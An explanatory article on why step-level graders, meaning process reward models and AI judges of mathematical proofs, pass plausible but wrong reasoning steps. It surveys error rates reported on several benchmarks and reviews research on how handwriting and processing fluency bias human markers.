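# Why step-level graders reward fluent but wrong reasoning, and how to detect it

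## What is a step-level grader, and when does it give a false positive?

A step-level grader scores each step of a piece of reasoning, as well as or instead of the final answer. Teachers grade this way when they give marks for working. AI researchers have done it since about 2022, because a language model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and because many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. The grader may be a person, a general language model that follows written marking rules, or a model trained for this task. People use the scores to find where a solution went wrong, to choose the best of several solutions, or to reward a model when training it to reason.

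All of these graders sometimes pass a wrong step, which is called a false positive. False positives do the most harm when the wrong step reads like competent mathematics, because readers then have no obvious reason to check it again.

### Two wrong steps

Take the equation √(x+6) = x. A student squares both sides to get x + 6 = x², rearranges this to x² − x − 6 = 0, and factorises: (x−3)(x+2) = 0. The quadratic has the roots 3 and −2, and so far nothing is wrong. The student must now say which of the two roots solve the original equation. A plain version of the next step might run:

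> The root makes sense when x is at least −6. Squaring doesn't change the answers there, so 3 and −2 both work.

And a polished one:

> On the domain x ≥ −6, where the radical is defined, squaring both sides is an equivalence. The two equations therefore have the same solution set, {−2, 3}.

Both versions make the same mistake. The sign √ stands for the non-negative root, so at x = −2 the left side is √4 = 2 and the right side is −2. Although a = b implies a² = b², a² = b² implies only that a = b or a = −b. Squaring would be an equivalence on x ≥ 0, where neither side is negative, and that condition excludes −2. The condition x ≥ −6 is true and resembles the check the step needs, but it does not exclude −2. The polished version is a plausible error, meaning a wrong step that uses the vocabulary, notation and form of a correct one. The two versions are a matched pair because they differ only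 in style and share the same logic.

In the second example, someone simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes and gets 1/4, which is right. The method is invalid, because cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the true value is 1/2. Comparing final answers catches the student's mistake about squaring, which gives the wrong answer {−2, 3}, but misses the invalid cancellation in 16/64 because the answer is correct.

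Language models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model is asked how many masks he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six masks he uses daily, and got the correct answer of 12. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked right-answer solutions by hand in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They found faulty steps in a substantial share of them, and the share was larger on harder problems.

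People also agree less about such cases. Uesato and colleagues had two annotators look for the first wrong step in solutions to problems that their model usually got wrong, and the annotators agreed 92% of the time. On solutions with right answers, where they judged whether all the reasoning was sound, they agreed 87% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) made the gap much wider, at 0.915 against 0.34. The second score is lower partly because two annotators who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance.

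### What people and AI judges take in and put out

A human marker gets the problem, the solution to be marked and usually some guidance. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of machine-written proofs with human verdicts, markers saw the problem, the proof without its author's name, and a reference solution if one existed. They judged each proof "correct" or "incorrect" with a written reason, and could flag borderline cases as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs.

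Olympiad marking is finer, with scores from 0 to 7. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts with competition experience mark 435 machine-written proofs on that scale. Each expert used a marking scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, so that a valid but unusual proof could still earn its marks. When more than one expert marked a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found similar agreement on 48 proofs in which they had planted errors. Two markers gave the same score on 58% of the proofs and came within a point on 85%. Studies of AI graders mostly treat the human score as correct, although it is uncertain by about a point.

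An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade a solution. It is given the problem and the solution, often with a reference solution and a rubric (written rules for giving or deducting credit). Ospanov and colleagues call the version with both aids the Full setting and the version with neither the Blind setting. One rubric that Ma and colleagues used for an American olympiad problem about polynomials gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three further stages of the proof. It caps the total at 5 if the final lemma is flawed and gives nothing for merely stating theorems. A language model drafted Ma and colleagues' rubrics, and the experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality.

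A step-level grader usually returns one total, with the step-by-step work in an accompanying explanation. Under the judge prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, the judge must list the checkpoints earned and the points for each, and must put mathematical validity above the marking scheme. Other prompts require a verdict on every step. In *PRISM* (2026), the judge must return one line per step, with a note of at most twelve words and a score of +1, 0 or −1. Any later step that depends on a wrong one also gets −1. Under that rule, the student's last line, "the solutions are −2 and 3", gets −1 along with the claim about squaring, even though it follows from that claim.

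The form of a judge's output does not show whether the judge examined the steps. A language model asked only for a verdict on the final answer may still work through the steps in its written reasoning first, as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### How a process reward model scores a step

A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. An outcome reward model learns to score a whole solution by whether the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school-level word problems. They showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", every step from the mistake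 on got "incorrect", and the PRM learned to predict these labels.

The two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer accuracy but different rates of reasoning errors. A model trained only on final answers, with an outcome reward model picking its best attempts, got 16.6% of problems wrong, and 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a bad step. For a model trained on human-written solutions, with a PRM picking its best attempts, the figures were 14.1% and 3.5%. About six months later, in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to harder competition problems and released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for single steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats PRM800K as the representative example of human step labelling, and many later PRMs were trained on it.

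In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the score of step t is

rₜ = σ( f(x, s₁, …, sₜ) )

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Later steps do not enter the formula. When a PRM scores the claim that squaring is an equivalence, it has the equation, the factorised quadratic and the claim itself to go on.

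PRMs have two common designs. A classifier PRM outputs only a score. Zhang and colleagues built one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with two small layers that produce a single value, which they read at the last token (word fragment) of each step. A generative PRM writes a critique of the step, then judges it. The score is often the model's probability for the word "yes" as a share of its probability for "yes" and "no" together. The generative PRM in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) instead writes a rationale for each step followed by a 0 or a 1. A person can at least inspect a written critique. It makes the student's error plain if it substitutes −2 into the equation, but it adds only length if it repeats the claim that squaring is an equivalence.

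PRM scores all lie between 0 and 1, but they measure different things. For Uesato and colleagues, the score is the probability that all steps so far are correct, while other PRMs rate only the current step. Still others learn from Monte Carlo labels, which researchers obtain by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. These PRMs estimate the chance of eventual success, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes them value models more than judges of correctness. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid and deserves a score near 0, but the chance of reaching the right answer from "16/64 = 1/4" is close to 1. A PRM that accurately estimates the chance of success will therefore give this invalid step a high score.

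### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores. Suppose a grader gives the student's four steps (squaring, factorising, the equivalence claim, the conclusion) invented scores of 0.98, 0.97, s and 0.95. The table shows the combined score under five rules, first when the grader catches the error in the equivalence claim (low s) and then when it misses the error (high s).

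| Rule | Bad step caught (s = 0.10) | Bad step passed (s = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 3.80 |

With the minimum or the product, one low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score. This suits mathematics, where a single error can invalidate a proof. The mean dilutes the error. The last-step rule does badly in the table because the invented grader judges each step by itself. If the score meant "all steps so far are correct", the conclusion would score low too and the rule would work.

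Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score best summarizes a solution for process reward models (PRMs) trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the minimum and the product of the step scores work better for PRMs trained on labels from people or AI judges. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports the same split. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also found the last step best for a PRM with Monte Carlo labels, and notes that this amounts to using the PRM like an outcome reward model. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because it fits the logic of proof, even though the mean did slightly better in its tests.

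The sum comes from reinforcement learning, where the standard value of an action is the total of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards discounted. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, object that this total grows with the number of steps. Five harmless extra steps at 0.95 each would add 4.75 to the student's score, far more than the bad step could subtract. They use the minimum instead, which they approximate by weighting each reward r in proportion to exp(−r/T). As T approaches zero, the weight shifts entirely to the step with the lowest reward.

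None of these rules corrects a false positive. Under the minimum rule, a solution with one bad step gets a low score only if the grader gives that step a low score.

### The error rates

The words "false positive" come from a two-by-two table. Suppose a grader goes through 100 steps, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Grader passes the step | Grader rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Step is right** | 76 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) |
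| **Step is wrong** | 12 (false positives) | 8 (true negatives) |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong steps that the grader passes, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-negative rate is the share of right steps that it rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, write the first as α = P(pass | wrong) and the second as β = P(reject | right). Overall accuracy hides the high false-positive rate. This grader is right on 84 of the 100 steps, but a grader that passed every step would be right on 80.

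Papers report grader errors in different ways. Some give accuracy on wrong steps, which is 1 − α, and some call α the leniency rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) treats an error as the positive case, so a false positive there would be a correct step that the grader rejects. The share of passed steps that are wrong (12 of 88 in the table, about 14%) is different from α and depends on how many of the graded steps are wrong. If a grader gives a score instead of a verdict, someone has to choose a pass mark, and raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

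The false positive rate for whole proofs can also differ from the rate for steps. If a grader accepts each wrong step with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it passes a proof with one wrong step 60% of the time and a proof with three wrong steps about 22% of the time.

A single false positive may be an accident, but over-crediting is a grader's systematic tendency to give high scores to plausible wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues say that current PRMs over-credit.

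### What a grader can wrongly pass

The student's claim about squaring is false, and no rubric would defend passing it. Other undeserved passes are harder to classify.

Suppose the student had written "−2 is extraneous, so x = 3" and stopped. The step is true but has a gap, because it gives no reason. Grading rules differ on such gaps. The rubric in *QED-Nano* (2026) gives conservative partial credit to a step that is plausible but under-justified. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels steps GOOD, OK or BAD, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as BAD. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for false information or for a step that must be undone to reach the right answer, and a gap may involve neither. Passing the same step can therefore be a false positive in one dataset and correct in another.

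A step can also be true but irrelevant. "The parabola y = x² − x − 6 has its vertex at x = 1/2" is correct but doesn't help solve x² − x − 6 = 0. Agrawal and colleagues go further and train their model to reject true statements that come too early, such as the final root of a quadratic before the working that leads to it. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) scores validity and redundancy separately.

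An empty step, such as "Let us now examine the structure of this equation carefully," makes no claim. *VersaPRM* labels encouragement such as "Good job!" as OK. But annotators can also penalize empty steps. One annotator working for Uesato and colleagues marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer, although the researchers thought the solution was correct.

How much an idle or empty step matters depends on the rule for combining step scores. If the rule takes the minimum, a high score for such a step changes nothing. If it takes the sum, the step adds undeserved credit, and if it takes the mean, the high score partly offsets a low score for a bad step elsewhere. A high score for a false claim or a serious gap can raise the overall score under every rule.

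### Two meanings of fluency

Fluent text reads smoothly and looks like competent work in its field. Processing fluency is a psychological term for the ease a reader feels in taking something in, which people can mistake for a sign of truth or quality. Fluent text is often easy to process, but not for every reader. To a mathematician, the polished step about squaring is the more fluent text, but a fourteen-year-old who has never met the phrase "solution set" will process the plain version more easily.

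Either kind of fluency could influence human markers. With a PRM, researchers can observe only the input text and the output score, so when Agrawal and colleagues write that such models reward fluency more than correctness, their claim is about the fluency of the text. Testing it takes a matched pair like the student's two versions, which differ in style but share the same logic. To test for processing fluency in people, an experimenter can keep the words the same and make them harder to read, for instance with a faint typeface.

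## How often do AI graders pass wrong reasoning?

Researchers measure a grader's false-positive rate by giving it solutions whose wrong steps are already known. Reported rates for single steps range from about 20% to about 90%. The rate depends on the grader, the difficulty of the mathematics and the test's definition of a wrong step, so it means little unless you know how the test was designed.

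### Planted errors and natural errors

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests graders on deliberately introduced errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified type of error, such as contradicting an earlier step, using a theorem where it does not apply, dropping a necessary condition or arguing in a circle. One category contains only correct solutions, to check that graders accept different routes to the same answer. The full set has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

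When researchers plant errors, they know what kind of fault each solution contains, but the faults may not resemble the ones models make on their own. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses natural errors. It collects 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from school arithmetic (the GSM8K dataset) to olympiad questions (Omni-MATH). Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using a reference solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts named the same step or agreed that there was no error.

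ProcessBench labels only the first error in each solution because it is debatable whether later steps are correct. If a solution wrongly computes x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still produce wrong results. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Process reward models on right and wrong steps

The table shows several graders' results on PRMBench, with figures from Agrawal and colleagues and Song and colleagues. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Thinking are general language models prompted as judges, and the rest are PRMs. The last column gives each grader's calculated overall accuracy if 20% of the steps were wrong.

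| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | False-positive rate | Accuracy if 20% of steps are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 78.6% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 69.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 81.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 76.8% |
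| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 78.0% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26.1% | 56.6% |

Most of these graders give too much credit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passes more than two-thirds of the wrong steps, and its model family is still competitive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the strongest overall on ProcessBench among the PRMs it compared.

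GenPRM-7B has the opposite fault: it catches nearly three-quarters of the wrong steps but also rejects almost half of the right ones. Song and colleagues report a similar result for Skywork-PRM-7B, which accepted 30.1% of right steps and rejected 79.7% of wrong ones. That result should be read with caution, because the overall score printed beside it is 36.2, while their main table gives the same model 65.1. Over-crediting is therefore common among PRMs but not universal.

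On ProcessBench, every grader did worse as the problems got harder. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K that located the first error in 53.1% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. It was far better at recognising correct solutions, with rates of 95.3% and 86.3%. Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, located 32.4% of first errors on GSM8K and 14.2% on Omni-MATH. The best grader they tested was OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before answering. The share of first errors it located fell only from 88.9% on GSM8K to 74.8% on Omni-MATH.

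These figures do not convert directly into false-positive rates. A grader can fail on a flawed ProcessBench solution either by accepting the incorrect step or by flagging an earlier, correct one. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B located the first error in 32.0% of flawed solutions but recognised only 0.8% of correct solutions as correct. It evidently reported errors in almost every solution, so many of its failures on flawed solutions were probably false alarms about correct steps.

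### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose again that 20 of every 100 steps are wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts about 76.3 of the 80 right steps and rejects 6.1 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is therefore 82.4%, even though it passes 13.9 of the 20 wrong steps. A grader that passed every step would be 80% accurate, which is higher than GPT-4o's 78.0% in the table.

In general, if w is the share of steps that are wrong, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate,

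accuracy = (1 − w)(1 − β) + w(1 − α).

When w is small, the first term dominates and α has little effect on accuracy. With the same α and β, the Qwen model would be 92% accurate on a set where 5% of the steps were wrong, and 68% accurate on one where 42% were wrong.

Precision, the share of passed steps that are right, also looks good when w is small. Agrawal and colleagues report that the Qwen model has a precision of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 69.3% on PRMBench.

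One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps. It does not depend on w, but it doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too harsh. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B both score about 63%, although one passes too much and the other rejects too much. ProcessBench uses the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which drops sharply when either is low. The Qwen model scores 46 on this measure and GenPRM scores 61. A low harmonic mean can still come from either leniency or harshness, and telling which requires the two separate rates.

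A grader's success at picking solutions with right answers is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose the best of eight solutions and compared the results with the PRMs' scores on PRMBench. The two rankings were almost unrelated. Math-Shepherd had the lowest step-level score of the seven but came second at choosing solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting step-level scores alongside answer accuracy. It also lists later step-level benchmarks, including Socratic-PRMBench, which uses finer error types, and ViLBench, which adds images.

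### Harder proofs

Most problems in PRMBench and ProcessBench have a single final answer, and the models that wrote the ProcessBench solutions are now weak. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested graders on proofs by stronger models. They gave 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar contests to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Human annotators labelled all 1,860 steps and judged 780 (42%) wrong. Under their strict standard, a step was wrong if it rested on an earlier error, left out a case, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions.

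The table gives results for eight of the 29 graders. In the last column, a solution passes only if the grader accepts every step.

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Flawed solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 9% |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 41% |
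| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 84% |

All eight accept most right steps but differ mainly in how many wrong steps they catch, and the weakest general models approve nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems themselves. They also found that more reasoning helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the harmonic mean of its two accuracies from 61 to 75.

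The Qwen PRM misses 78% of the wrong steps but passes only 22% of the flawed solutions, because it also rejects about one correct step in ten, and a single rejected step fails the whole solution. It also fails 44% of the correct solutions. Rejecting a flawed solution is therefore weak evidence that a grader has found the flaw. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first wrong step, it identified that step in only 63% of them.

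A grader can miss a small gap in reasoning. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. The annotators caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, passed the step without mentioning it.

The rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded solutions by all three models, and all three graders caught mistakes most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions. A false-positive rate measured on weak models' solutions will therefore probably underestimate the rate for stronger models' solutions.

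### AI judges on university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of AI judges with human experts on whole proofs. It uses 272 problems from ten fields, at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, reworded so that models could not simply recall a published solution. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded them, each working in their own area. They gave scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed if it got at least 0.9. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

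The table compares three of the judges with the experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The false-negative rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other columns rather than reported.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

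DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, but partly because its errors cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 would fail 83 of the 677 and pass 128 of the 323, for a total of 722 passes. It would therefore grade about one proof in five wrong, which comparing pass rates alone would not reveal.

Some false positives are proofs that are nearly right. Experts typically give 0.75 to a proof with a sound structure and a subtle but fatal gap, so a judge that gives it 0.9 has passed a bad proof. Gonzalez and colleagues found many such proofs in mathematical analysis, including some that confuse pointwise with uniform convergence. The false-positive rate counts these the same as proofs that are wrong from the first line.

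Newer models have superseded all seven judges. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, the slightly newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The QEDBench figures for GPT-5.2 Pro work out at about 77%, though on different proofs and with a different standard for passing. As on Hard2Verify, the weaker graders were mainly more lenient. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. Naik and colleagues reverse the terms, calling an accepted flawed proof a "false negative".

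Strong judges can also disagree widely. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from research mathematics. In its February 2026 results, GPT-5 accepted 3% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 29%. The two judges were much closer on GPT-5's own proofs, accepting about 30% and 35% respectively. There are no human verdicts to compare with these figures, so it is unclear which judge was wrong, but the 26-point gap means that at least one of them made many errors.

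AI graders are also lenient outside mathematics. *OSReward* (2026) had eight AI judges decide whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer, and 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% when tasks took more than 16 steps. The judges saw only the last few screenshots, so they could not confirm that the agents had done the earlier work properly.

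### Where graders are too harsh

On QEDBench, whether AI judges scored proofs above or below the experts depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to steps that specialists leave unstated. An expert reading a standard contour integral accepts that a certain term vanishes, while the judge deducts marks because the proof does not derive it.

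Unusual but valid methods cause similar problems even in elementary algebra. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well language models check solutions to linear equations, where a program can label every step exactly. Models that did well on textbook solutions often failed on valid solutions that used a different method, particularly when they had to find the first wrong step.

Instructions can also make a judge reject too many correct proofs. One of the three prompts that Naik and colleagues tried demands a strict step-by-step check. With that prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

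Training can also produce a harsh grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. The review still concludes that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting, and cites a language model with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on competition problems.

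The same AI judge can be too lenient with one model and too strict with another, even on a single topic. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, an AI judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, while human experts passed 12%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write out its reasoning, the judge passed 9% of its proofs and the experts passed 18%. The judge's percentages are all close to multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests a small set of problems, so a few verdicts could account for either gap.

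### How reliable are the human labels?

A false positive here means that the grader passed a step labelled wrong, but some of those labels may be mistaken. For PRMBench, five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and found that the errors had been planted correctly in over 92% of them. If 8% of the steps labelled wrong were actually right, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed those as often as it passes other right steps, its true false-positive rate would be about 67% instead of 69%. Labelling mistakes on this scale therefore cannot explain the high rate.

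The definition of a wrong step matters more. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the task is to compute a product that reduces to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o inserted a detour that uses the formula for the sum of two sines. The detour contains a false calculation, but the benchmark also labels two correct steps as wrong: the formula itself, sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a+b)/2) cos((a−b)/2), and the later remark that the detour does not help to compute the product. A grader that passes either of these steps is counted as giving a false positive.

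PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as errors, and the two categories devoted to them hold about 27% of all the steps labelled wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does little better than chance on these categories. Even if it passed every wrong step in them, it would have to pass about 58% of the other wrong steps to reach its overall pass rate of 69%. The broad definition of an error therefore raises the overall rate but doesn't account for most of it.

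People also made mistakes on PRMBench. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent graded a sample of 450 solutions, and their combined score was 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best model.

On ProcessBench, the experts often disagreed about where a solution first went wrong. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts all named the same step for 47.8% of the flawed solutions and all agreed on 80.1% of the correct ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 66.7% and 95.9%. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the errors that are hardest to locate, which graders probably miss more often.

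QEDBench assigned two experts to each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the judges, had drafted the rubrics, which could have favoured it. But the experts revised the drafts, and Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family.

The Hard2Verify labels went through an initial marking and three reviews, and a typical solution took 90 minutes to mark. The annotators could use language models as aids. If both an annotator's language model and the grader under test missed a fluent error, the label and the grader's verdict would agree, and the measured false-positive rate would be too low.

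## Are human markers swayed by fluency, notation and confidence?

Researchers judge AI graders against human verdicts, so it matters whether style influences the humans too. It clearly does in essay marking, where teachers give the same text a lower mark when the handwriting is worse. The evidence in mathematics is thinner. A famous name can make mathematicians more willing to trust an argument they are unsure about, and a meaningless equation impresses people with little mathematical training. None of these experiments had mathematicians mark plain and polished versions of the same wrong step, so they don't show how many false positives fluency causes in mathematics marking.

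### Handwriting, spelling and typing

In 1927 a researcher named James had teachers mark four average compositions by school pupils, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers marked them again, after James had switched the handwriting of two. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reports that the more legible copies scored 9 points higher.

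Graham and colleagues combined the results of 17 papers on how presentation affects marks. In most of the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, teachers or trainee teachers marked matched pairs that differed only in presentation. The typing experiments compared handwritten work with typed copies that kept its errors. The table shows the average change in the mark, in standard deviations. A drop of one standard deviation takes a paper from the middle of the class to about the 16th percentile.

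| Change in presentation | Experiments | Average change in mark |
|---|---|---|
| Less legible handwriting, school pupils' work | 5 | −1.03 |
| Less legible handwriting, college students' work | 4 | −0.39 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |

In most of the experiments on handwriting, spelling and grammar, the markers were supposed to judge the content. The effects varied in odd ways that the averages don't show. In one experiment, misspelling 3% of the words lowered the mark by 0.59 standard deviations, while in another, misspelling 13% had no effect. The handwriting experiments also gave the markers no training in scoring, whereas olympiad markers have a detailed marking scheme. All the texts were essays or stories.

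Typing lowered marks even though type is usually easier to read than handwriting. In one study that Graham and colleagues discuss, markers preferred handwritten essays even though they were harder to read. The markers seemed to sympathise with the writers and sometimes filled in gaps for them. The researchers suspected that markers expect typed work to be more polished. Presentation therefore changes more than ease of reading. Machine-written proofs are always typed, so the handwriting results apply to them only if some more general mechanism affects the marking of both essays and proofs.

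*On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder, Alt and colleagues, 2010) found in three experiments that people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was legible, and traced the effect to ease of reading. Markers who were warned that legibility might influence them showed less of this bias.

A follow-up by Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues tested another explanation, that readers guess the writer's gender from the handwriting and mark accordingly. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (2012) reports a pre-test and two experiments with a total of 132 students at a German university. The essays varied in quality, and one group of readers saw each essay in neat handwriting while another saw it in poor handwriting. The groups swapped from one essay to the next, so neither received all the neat ones. The bias appeared in both experiments, and guesses about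 gender did not account for it. However, the readers were students, and experienced teachers might behave differently.

Some teachers may also lower marks for poor handwriting on purpose. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print*, gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had marked at 80%. The copies differed in legibility, writing tool and decoration such as colour and underlining. The teachers let these features affect the mark only when they considered them fair and relevant. An instruction about what the mark is for would change the mark of a teacher who believes that neat work deserves more credit, but a warning about bias would not.

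### Why ease of reading can feel like truth

*Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) reviews the theory of processing fluency, the usual explanation for the legibility bias. A statement can feel easy to read because the print is clear, because the reader has seen it before, or because it is part of a coherent explanation. People interpret this ease using rules of thumb, for instance that an easy statement is familiar and a familiar statement is probably true. They often do this without noticing where the ease came from, so clear print can lead them to judge the content more favourably.

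Several findings fit this account. People are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated, and also when it is printed in stronger contrast to its background. Remembering the statement might explain the first effect, but it doesn't explain the second. In another experiment, people recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, then rated their own assertiveness. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive. Six examples are easier to recall than twelve, and people apparently judged by that ease rather than by the number of examples.

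If people are misreading the source of a feeling, showing them the source should weaken the effect, as it did for the essay markers who were warned. But warnings do not always work. In other experiments, people expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, even when told to disregard the size. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that explaining how a feature biases judgment may help more than telling people to ignore it. They add that people find it hard to know how much to correct, so a warned marker may be too harsh on neat work.

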